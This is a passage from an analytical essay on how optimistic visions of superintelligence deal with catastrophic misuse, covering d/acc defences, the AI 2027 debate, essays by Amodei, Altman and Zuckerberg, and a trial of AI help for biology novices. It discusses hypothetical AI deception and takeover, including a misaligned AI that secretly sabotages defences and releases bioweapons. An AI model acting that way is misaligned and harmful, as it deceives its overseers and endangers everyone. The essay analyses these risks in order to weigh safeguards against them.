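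Nielsen uses a rough estimate by the researcher Carl Shulman to suggest that something similar could work for disease. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, or BSL-3, handle dangerous airborne germs. Shulman observed that this space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco real estate prices, with both very roughly in the range of $1,000 a square foot. If biological disasters became common or severe enough, a rich society could therefore afford to secure all its buildings. The design would have to change, because a laboratory keeps germs in and a home would need to keep them out.

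At $1,000 per square foot, giving each of the world's eight billion people 100 square feet of protected space would cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of present world output. Installing filters and ultraviolet lamps in ordinary buildings would cost far less than building full laboratories. If superintelligence made the economy ten times larger, even the laboratories would cost less than a year's output. The idea therefore looks extravagant today but fairly reasonable in many of the futures that optimists describe.

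Nielsen also mentions a more speculative idea from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs Red Queen Bio. People would wear devices that detect a threat in the environment and adjust the wearer's immune system in response. This could protect someone outdoors or in a poorly built house, but the wearer would have to trust a machine that changes their body in real time.

Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and would suffer the harm themselves. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, partly because crashes are bad for business. Markets do worse when the harm falls on other people. A landlord who installs filters pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would have infected. Buterin sees a similar problem with open-source defences, which are hard to sell because anyone can copy them. He has worked on new ways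 to fund them.

In *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) imagine people and AI systems forming coalitions that pay for shared defences, such as early detection of disease and software that engineers can prove secure. They point out that a coalition that spends everything on protection has nothing left to make it worth joining, but they guess that defence will be cheap enough to avoid this.

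### The d/acc world

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* pairs its Tool AI scenario with a d/acc scenario. The same two authors wrote both, and Buterin was among the contributors. The d/acc scenario describes a future of bottom-up coordination and privacy-preserving infrastructure, with defence built in from the start.

Much of that defence is ordinary infrastructure. A reader commenting on the Foresight Institute's launch post quoted several examples. Solar panels and batteries earn money by selling services to the electricity grid, and can disconnect from it to keep a neighbourhood running in a blackout. Local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The reader objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, and that farms under artificial light waste energy. Still, communities in the scenario have a reason to build these things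 before a disaster, because some of the equipment pays for itself.

This world would probably have too many people capable of mass destruction, because it spreads technology on purpose. It relies on everyone else's defences to stop an attacker. Backup power would help a lot after a cyberattack on the grid, but would do little against a pathogen. For protection against pathogens, readers have to assume that this world also has the filters and testers from Buterin's own story.

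The scenario best answers the question of who runs the safeguard. Thousands of communities do, so a would-be dictator can't capture all of it by taking one office. But nobody clearly has the job of finding unprotected places. The scenario lists "Resilience Inequality" as a problem because rich communities can afford backup systems that last for days, while poorer regions remain vulnerable. The damage from a power failure in a poor region may stay there, but a pathogen that starts spreading in one can reach everybody whose defences are imperfect.

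The Foresight Institute also has a tool that scores ideas about the future from zero to five on how democratic, decentralized, defensive and differential they are. An idea is differential if it speeds up defence more than offence. This is worth measuring, but a society could pursue ideas with full marks and still lose if attackers started far enough ahead.

Adding some limits on AI could improve this world. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers, who co-wrote both scenarios, discussed how they could be combined. The benefits would multiply, because the defences would face only the attackers who got past the limits. But people in the combined world would have less powerful personal AI than d/acc promises.

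### The argument over *AI 2027*

Besides its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* has a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down and everyone dies. This ending's version of Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin's essay leaves aside whether AI could progress that fast, and argues that killing everyone would be much harder for Consensus-1 than the scenario suggests.

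Buterin's main objection is that the story makes the leading AI enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though people in the story have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humanity, and he admits these measures don't protect against mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. But an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

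Kokotajlo replied that by then there would be nobody independent to build the defences. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, so that almost all new technology comes from the AIs that are planning the attack. Those AIs could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. People couldn't rely on personal AIs either, because in this ending nobody learns in time how to make a powerful AI loyal to anyone. He added that a power grid that a superintelligence can't hack wouldn't protect France from an army of robots. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about sabotage, and doubted that hundreds of AI companies would help if they all trained their systems in much the same way.

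Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, was less pessimistic. OpenBrain's staff, he said, could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts make a separate list. If the AI's list left out a good idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence. He said outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and few people would take the company's failure to adopt them as proof of bad intentions. He conceded that the evidence might matter more if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and pushed for defences. This part of the argument therefore depends more on how suspicious people are than on how well filters work.

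They also disagreed about how much a lead of a few months matters. Kokotajlo thinks that trustworthy AIs six months behind the hostile ones would probably lose. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making its AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson answered that a takeover and building new infrastructure would both take years, so a six-month gap seems fine. His argument is persuasive if the attacker needs factories and armies, but less so for a biological attack, which might need one laboratory while the defenders have to install equipment in millions of buildings.

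Kokotajlo's objection to armouring the sheep was more general. He agreed that armour is better where it is possible, and that a world where violent crime couldn't succeed would be better than one with police. But societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because making everyone impossible to kill isn't feasible. He would decide case by case. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on defence alone, because if a much worse weapon appeared and armour wasn't feasible, the society would have to return to interception.

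Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, but a question he had asked applies to it. If defensive AI should always stay ahead of destructive AI, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions that other chatbots have encouraged, and why didn't anyone build it beforehand? He added that even Covid didn't lead governments to end risky research on viruses or invest massively in defences. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, since defenders did get a powerful model before the public. But software companies had an obvious interest in fixing their own products. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for measures like filtering the air of every school and bus, because nobody has a comparable interest in doing that.

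Much of this exchange concerns a hostile superintelligence, which is a harder opponent than a few people using a cheap superintelligence. If the AIs are trustworthy, nobody sabotages the defences from inside, and the defenders have models at least as good as the attackers'. Most of Kokotajlo's reply then no longer applies, but his comparison with murder still does, as does Yudkowsky's doubt that people prepare in advance.

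Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI, though he favours international control of AI development, and he accepts that more time would leave more room for defences. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in a few pages, explaining what people would build now, where events would diverge from the original and how the takeover would fail. He predicted that Buterin would find this difficult, because the defences would have to be ready before the AIs could undermine the people building them.

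### Time to build the armour

Buterin had already accepted part of this criticism. He wrote in January 2025 that the best argument against d/acc came from people who expected AGI within about three years, since nobody could install so much equipment that quickly. He suggested two ways to gain time.

The milder option is legal liability. The law could make people who use, offer or develop AI pay for the harm it causes, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks during a catastrophe. A hospital or a power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers in advance. But lawsuits would do little against a military, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster, or after a catastrophe that leaves no courts.

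If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't easily exempt its own army. The scheme wouldn't cover consumer laptops.

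Buterin calls both measures temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. The measures also make d/acc less decentralized than it first appears. Even a brief pause would require a few institutions to have power over nearly all advanced AI, although that power to withhold a signature is much narrower than universal surveillance.

### Sensors, building codes and compulsion

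A world of filters and testers would still have some monitoring and compulsion. Nielsen observes that surveillance is important for preventing fires, plane crashes, epidemics and the spread of nuclear weapons. Surveillance also gives those who conduct it power over those they watch, so he wants technical limits on that power instead of trust in the authorities.

Depending on their design, disease detectors could reveal almost as little about the people in a room as a smoke alarm does. A device that reads every genetic sequence in the air will pick up human DNA along with viruses, and a network of pocket testers could reveal who was ill and where they had been. The cryptography in Buterin's story is meant to prevent this, so privacy depends on the security of both that cryptography and the devices that run it. A government that later wanted to track people would already have many of the sensors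 in place.

Building standards are openly coercive. A landlord who refuses to install fire exits faces inspections and fines, and a clean air law would need much the same enforcement. But this familiar kind of coercion applies mainly to owners and builders, gives them time to comply, and involves inspections that end once the ventilation has been checked. Someone can consistently accept such standards while objecting to being recorded all day.

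Rules for behaviour are a harder case. In Buterin's 2042, people choose to wear masks and stay at home, and he criticizes the coercive distancing and vaccine mandates of the Covid years. But voluntary action can fall just short. In the example at the start of this section, the outbreak shrinks if 60% of people follow the advice, but if only 40% do, each infected person infects about 1.08 others and the outbreak grows. A government would then be under great pressure to make the advice compulsory. The way to avoid this is to rely more on filters and lamps, which work without anyone's cooperation, and to build in enough margin that outbreaks shrink even if most people ignore the advice.

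Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 concede that if the world favours offence, there may not be much anyone can do. A commenter on their essay thought more was possible, because communities that could prove to each other that they were building only defences might safely build enough of them to hold even where attack takes fewer resources than defence. Where attack takes so few resources that no amount of defence would be enough, the commenter saw only two options: agreements not to develop the technology, or a central authority strong enough to keep people safe.

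## Futures that never face the choice

Many of the best-known hopeful descriptions of life with superintelligence leave out what a few malicious people would do, or mention it only in a phrase. They therefore contain no freedom tags, restricted models or air filters, and no choice between policing people, controlling AI systems and building defences.

Writers leave the subject out in three ways. Some say they are writing about benefits and will leave the risks for another time. Others assume that people have already avoided disaster, so they can ask about other things. Still others promise superintelligence to everyone without explaining what would stop the few who would use it to kill. The last omission is the most serious, although some of the writers best known for this promise have written more about misuse than one might expect.

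### Amodei's world where everything goes right

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says at the start of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he is describing what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right". Until then he had mostly talked about risks, because he thought people's choices could greatly change them, while market forces would probably deliver many of the benefits anyway. But he thinks people need an inspiring vision to fight for as well as a plan to deal with the risks.

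Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it could speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. He hopes it could help defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years.

Some of the techniques Amodei has in mind could also do great harm. For example, he mentions using gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population by themselves, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This would take one or a few central actions, whereas a treatment has to reach millions of people one by one. A technique that spreads from a single release would be just as convenient for an attacker.

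The essay does discuss power between states. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better by accepting the same bargain. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

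In Bostrom's terms, a coalition this dominant would provide global governance, so Amodei's hopeful world includes one of the two capacities a vulnerable world might need. But military superiority over other countries wouldn't stop a lone attacker at home. The race to achieve that superiority could also be dangerous, since a government that expects to lose its independence permanently has a reason to act before the coalition is ready.

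Amodei also imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Dictators couldn't block or censor it. It would help dissidents a great deal, but someone would still have to stop it from helping terrorists. The company providing it could do that if it could see users' requests without the dictator seeing them too.

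Near the end, Amodei compares his hopes to the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels. He thinks the Culture's values tend to win because fairness, cooperation and autonomy appeal to basic human intuitions and bring people onto the same side. That may well be true of most people, but with a Type-1 vulnerability, a few exceptions could devastate civilization. In the novels, the Minds watch for such people.

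### The sequel about risks

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel. He says the earlier essay was about a civilization that had already addressed the risks, and he now wants to describe how to get there. He discusses five groups of risks, including the use of AI by individuals and small groups for mass destruction.

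Amodei adds to the arithmetic of N, p and s by pointing out that ability and motive rarely go together today. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, though there are exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI could guide such a person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

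If he is right, cheap superintelligence would raise p as well as N. Suppose that 10,000 specialists each have a one-in-100-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and that the chance for a member of the general population is one in a million. The specialists would make one attempt every 10,000 years on average. If a billion ordinary people had the same ability, they would make about 1,000 attempts a year. Attempts would increase ten-million-fold because there would be 100,000 times as many capable people, and each would be 100 times as likely to attempt an attack.

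Amodei thinks the best objection is one he rarely hears, that people might not carry out a biological attack even if they could. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take more patience than most of them have. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible. But he considers this flimsy protection when millions of people could attack over several years, especially since ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, can be very patient.

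Amodei wants AI companies to train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to add classifiers, as Anthropic does. On some Anthropic models, classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests. A competitor could save money by removing them, so he concludes that the law may have to require such safeguards. He would start by making companies disclose more about their models, then add narrow rules as the evidence of danger improved. He thinks the time for such rules on bioweapons may be close. He also supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In an MIT study he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

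Amodei also favours early detection, air disinfection and faster vaccines, but he expects less from them than Buterin does, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organize the response. He thinks prevention has to be the main protection until that changes.

Amodei rejects the High-tech Panopticon's approach. He calls domestic mass surveillance with AI a bright red line, and thinks some uses of it should count as crimes against humanity. He notes that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now use the recordings to work out each citizen's loyalties. He would support a new law, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, against such abuses.

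Together, the two essays describe a future that relies mainly on controlling AI systems, with some biological defences and a powerful coalition of democracies. A company that checks every request for signs of a weapon also monitors people on a huge scale, which is a difficulty for Amodei's red line. Its monitoring has to differ from the surveillance he rules out in what the company looks for and whom it tells. A government could press the company to change both.

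### Worlds that start out solved

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* assumes that people have solved various problems, including the misuse of AI. Objecting that somebody might release a pathogen misses the point, because the book deliberately sets that danger aside. Bostrom can hardly have overlooked it, since he had analyzed it at length five years earlier.

Still, how people solved the problem could affect Bostrom's question about meaning. Constant recording might make them guarded and conventional, as he warns elsewhere, and an AI guardian like the one in Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" world might leave them without real challenges. Relying on air filters would leave people more privacy and more room to take risks. Readers who use the book to decide what future to aim for, as Bostrom hoped some would, need to know what kind of protection that future includes.

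The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, made a similar assumption in a contest whose results came out in 2022. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful and plausible accounts of the world in 2045. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries entered and 20 became finalists. Each team had to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two stories about a day in someone's life and short answers to a set of questions.

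The organizers fixed several facts about 2045 in advance:

- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- Humanity has avoided major wars and every other kind of global catastrophe.
- Life isn't dystopian, and people have good reason for hope.

An attack that killed 15% of humanity would clearly break these rules. A smaller one might not, because the rules allow for "ongoing challenges". The balance of power also removes much of the danger of a first strike or a reckless race, since no power is far enough ahead to dominate the others.

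The rules fixed the outcome but left open how people achieved it. In the announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the organizers said they wanted participants to focus on how people might avoid catastrophe. That is a sensible use of an assumption, but a team could still satisfy the rules with rather poor safeguards, because AGI needed to have existed for only five years. A civilization with a 1% risk of devastation each year has about a 95% chance of surviving five years, and even at 10% a year it has a 59% chance. Teams would have needed much better safeguards if the organizers had asked for a world that had lived with AGI for a century.

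### What protects the winning worlds

The best entries do contain safeguards, mostly institutions. The Future of Life Institute (2023) describes the winner, "To Light" by Mako Yass, as a world in which AI developers agree on an inspection process that exposes dangers before anyone releases a system. In the institute's podcast about the entry, Yass calls for global collaboration and for tests that could reveal what an AI really intends and expects. For example, an inspector might ask an AI whether it expects anything like humans to exist in 100 years if it gets unmonitored internet access.

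This is substantial global governance, because a country that skipped the inspections could endanger the rest. But the tests are mainly for detecting AI systems with dangerous plans of their own. A system without such plans could pass and still help a user who had dangerous plans, unless inspectors also tested how it responded to malicious requests.

"Core Central", by a team of seven academics, won a second prize and imagines a much stronger authority. As the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* describes it, a single centralized AGI system governs the whole world, which eventually moves beyond nation states. Such a system could supply both preventive policing and global governance. It would also make the question of who runs the safeguard hardest to answer, because people who disagreed with it would have no other government to turn to.

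Another second-prize entry, "Peace Through Prophecy", explores new ways for people to govern themselves and coordinate. In its podcast about this world, the Future of Life Institute asks whether governments will take destabilizing technologies seriously before a dramatic event, such as an AI-driven war, forces them to. Better coordination would help with nearly every safeguard, from treaties to vaccines. But if governments need a disaster before they adopt it, the first disaster has to be small enough to survive, and only the contest's rules guarantee that it will be.

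In "Hall of Mirrors", which won third prize, people survive partly by keeping AGI away from the rest of the world. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, one of the story's creators called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in the story and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. The creator's best guess was that people will survive, because AGI will arrive much more slowly. This view is far more pessimistic than the contest's premise suggests. Because the rules required a happy ending, the story's ending is weak evidence about the odds of survival.

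### Altman and unlimited genius

Promising superintelligence to everyone makes the problem harder, because keeping the promise would raise N. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a very strong version of this promise in *Three Observations* (2025). He writes that by 2035 anyone should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had together, and that people should have "unlimited genius" to direct however they can imagine.

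He also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 million in AI today would cost $1 in six years. A high price would therefore keep dangerous uses out of reach only briefly.

In this essay, Altman accepts that safety and individual empowerment require trade-offs, and he expects some safety limits to be unpopular. But he wants to lean towards empowerment, including more open-source releases, because he thinks the other likely path is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. So he explicitly rejects mass surveillance, which is one answer to the vulnerable world hypothesis. He doesn't specify what limits he would accept, or mention that someone might use their unlimited genius to kill people.

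Altman also leaves out a third path, in which the first leads to the second. If several people with personal superintelligences destroyed cities, a democratic public might demand the surveillance he hopes to avoid. Supporters of empowerment therefore have particular reason to prevent the first attack.

A commenter on *Altman blog on post-AGI world*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection more bluntly, arguing that a world where everyone has a superintelligent assistant is inherently unstable because human bodies and minds are so easy to attack. In the commenter's view, refusing harmful requests wouldn't be enough, because a user could ask for help with harmless-looking parts of a dangerous project or use the assistant to build another assistant without limits. The commenter could think of ways to make such a world stable, but they all looked incredibly authoritarian.

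Other commenters proposed safeguards. One suggested that a single superintelligence could keep everyone safe while personal assistants did as much or as little as their owners wanted. Another thought that properly aligned AIs would not design bioweapons for misanthropes. Altman had described neither. The commenter who raised the problem overstates it, since cleaner air and secure software also make a society more stable and are hardly authoritarian. But the commenter is right that readers of *Three Observations* have to add the safeguard themselves.

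Altman's next essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), comes closest to ignoring the problem entirely, since it never mentions destructive misuse or surveillance. He recommends solving the alignment problem first, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. He also imagines robots that dig up raw materials, run factories and build more robots. Scarcity might then also offer less protection against misuse.

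Altman does say that the safety issues need solving "technically and societally", and that users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides on. His definition of an aligned AI could be read as a safeguard, since such an AI acts towards what people collectively want over the long term. Hardly anybody wants a plague, so an AI aligned in that sense should refuse to help a doomsday cult cause one. But he also promises that the technology will be extremely personalized, and he doesn't explain what happens when one user's wishes conflict with everyone else's.

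Altman mostly trusts people to adapt. He expects some things to go really wrong and society to learn from them quickly. Societies have dealt with many new technologies this way, but they have to survive their mistakes to learn from them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, liked much of Altman's essay but complained that it was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it won't be.

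Altman knew the subject well. In 2023 he had co-written *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, which describes superintelligence as more powerful than any earlier technology in both its benefits and its dangers. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) returns to misuse, warning that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen and calling for countermeasures that work whatever the pathogen is. He adds that OpenAI may sometimes need to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He can also imagine periods when people have to give up some empowerment in exchange for resilience. This is a real answer, and it puts his later position fairly close to the futures that rely on defence, but it also makes the original promise conditional.

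### Zuckerberg and the balance of power

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a superintelligence of their own. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasts this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work while people live on a dole. He mentions "novel safety concerns" and says Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it releases as open source. He doesn't name a particular misuse or say who would prevent it.

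Mark Zuckerberg expects people's main computers to be devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears throughout the day. Bostrom described nearly the same hardware in one version of the High-tech Panopticon. Meta's glasses would be voluntary and would work for the wearer instead of the police. Zuckerberg's future leaves out policing, but if most people wore the glasses, a frightened government would find much of a surveillance system already in place.

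By August 2026 Zuckerberg had a much fuller position. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* discusses cyberattacks and bioterrorism directly. He opposes reducing risk by restricting what individuals can do with AI, because he thinks such restrictions lead to centralization. His general rule is that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers. Police and armies would run the same models on more computers, and would sometimes have better models.

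His argument for wide access starts with lawyers. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they could find and fix the weaknesses first.

The comparison works fairly well for software but is less convincing for disease, because a sick person's AI can't stop a virus directly. It can help design a vaccine, but somebody still has to test, make and distribute it. Zuckerberg seems to recognize the difference, since his proposals for biology are more restrictive. He wants AI companies to keep reducing biological risks in their models, and governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling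 knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

He admits that nobody knows how likely such attacks are. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. If harmful examples begin to appear, he would change the strategy. That is reasonable if the first attacks are small, but if one release of a pathogen can kill billions, there might not be a small attack first.

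Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, which is in tension with his promise of a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user does. A cult member would presumably choose the private mode. Meta could still train its models to refuse dangerous requests there, but it couldn't notice someone disguising a request in thousands of different ways until one worked.

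Releasing model weights openly weakens even the refusals. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta would release the weights of two models, Muse Glimmer and a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The board could be a useful check if it is willing to hold a model back.

This later letter belongs with the futures that rely on defence, though it differs from Buterin's programme. Buterin wants to spread the defences among towns and households, while Zuckerberg gives the strongest ones to the state and hopes that well-equipped citizens will keep it in check. The difference is plainer in the answers that Altman's and Zuckerberg's texts give to four of the five questions about a depicted world:

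| Text | Who has the capability | What stops attackers | Who runs the safeguard | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three Observations* | Everyone | Unspecified limits | Not stated | Not stated |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Nearly everyone | Alignment and "broad bounds" | Developers and "society" | People learn and adapt |
| *Personal Superintelligence* | Everyone | Unspecified precautions, some limits on open source | Meta | Not stated |
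| *Our principles* | As many people as possible | Safer models, defences against any pathogen | AI companies and governments, with others | People may trade empowerment for resilience |
| *The Future is for Everyone* | Everyone | Stronger defenders, control of materials, new cures | Governments and AI companies | They change the strategy |

### Does a vision need a security plan?

These visions of the future have a good defence, because they need not be security plans. The Future of Life Institute started its contest because media depictions of the future are overwhelmingly dystopian, and people who see only disasters may have trouble agreeing on what they want. Amodei similarly argues that fear is not enough to motivate people. An essay also can't cover everything, and a chapter about malaria would be no more accurate if it discussed bioweapons at length.

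The defence works when the benefit doesn't depend on which safeguard people choose. A malaria vaccine saves as many lives in a country with strict surveillance as in one with none. Most of the benefits Amodei hopes for in medicine and economic growth are like this, provided that civilization survives. The defence also works for *Deep Utopia*, as long as readers treat the book as an inquiry into meaning and not as evidence that a solved world is likely.

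An optimistic future fails the test when the safeguard it lacks would take away part of what its author promises. One way to check is to add the mildest safeguard that could plausibly work and see how much of the promise is left. If it is enough for models to refuse to help with weapons, "unlimited genius" becomes genius with a few forbidden subjects, and nearly everyone would barely notice the change. But if providers also have to watch for people who get around the refusals, a fully private mode becomes hard to justify. If even that isn't enough, open-weight models have to be given up too, and a future of individual freedom starts to look like the centralized one that Altman and Zuckerberg reject.

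How much of the future in Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* would have to be given up depends mostly on how well defences can work, which nobody knows yet. If they can withstand nearly every attack, the essay may need little more than an extra paragraph about vaccines and secure software. If they can't, Altman has promised more freedom than his world could safely provide.

Readers can also fill the gap by assuming an AI so wise that it never helps the wrong person. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post written after a discussion with Altman, warns against relying on this. It supports training guardrails into models but argues that a model's good personality can't replace checks and balances among people. Developers would have to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future. This is a problem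 for any plan to align one superintelligence first and distribute power afterwards.

Leaving out policing matters more in an essay by Altman or Zuckerberg than in a novel, because they run companies that intend to build what they describe, and readers can fairly treat their essays as plans. Amodei had hesitated to write about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. His sequel is the best reply to that suspicion, although it came 15 months later.

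A company that offers superintelligence only through its own service can postpone some of these questions, because it can add restrictions when a danger appears, but one that releases the weights has to answer them before the release, because it can't take back downloaded copies.

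## Would destructive power really spread faster than defence?

Altman and Zuckerberg can keep their promises only if defences still work when nearly everyone has a superintelligence. People who worry about a vulnerable world expect AI to give many people the means of mass destruction before anyone can protect against it. Buterin and Zuckerberg expect defenders to keep up, since they outnumber the attackers and can use the same AI.

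They disagree about whether the chance that an attempt succeeds (s in the earlier arithmetic) would fall as fast as the number of people able to attack (N) rises. Nobody has measured either number for a weapon that could devastate civilization, but some measurements on a smaller scale are relevant.

### Novices in a laboratory

Amodei fears that AI could lead an untrained person through the whole process of making a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether AI gives beginners the necessary skills. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

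For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory, working on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedure and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests probably don't explain the results.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected:

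| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 had not turned beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

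If a weapon took five such steps and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, about five times as many novices would finish. At 2.6 times per step, the top of the range, about 120 times as many would. These figures are only rough, because the steps of a real project depend on one another and a step that usually succeeds can't become 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Even a 120-fold increase wouldn't mean that a billion people could build the weapon if hardly any of them could to begin with.

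The participants' difficulties help explain why later models might do better. The AI often got genetic sequences wrong and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Models have since become more accurate at this kind of work. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. An AI that could watch a beginner's hands through a camera and correct mistakes might remove much of the difficulty of the manual work, and so might equipment that did it for them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

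The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A biology graduate is better able than a beginner to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question, so AI may help people with some training much more. Aum Shinrikyo recruited educated people, so making graduates more capable would matter even if beginners stayed harmless.

On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project or avoid the police.

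Anthropic's limits on Fable's biology answers and Altman's warning about new pathogens suggest that developers take the danger from their newest models more seriously than the trial alone would justify. But neither measures how much the models would help an attacker. The experts' forecasts for this trial were far too high, which is a reason for caution about the survey in which experts expected AI to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic fivefold.

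### A race to fix the web

In software, defenders have already had to race attackers who have AI. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Google's Wiz team also used AI to find the problem independently some weeks later. There were two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

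The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Calif was able to exploit them with AI's help. In the arithmetic, s can rise without any change to the defences, because attackers have better tools.

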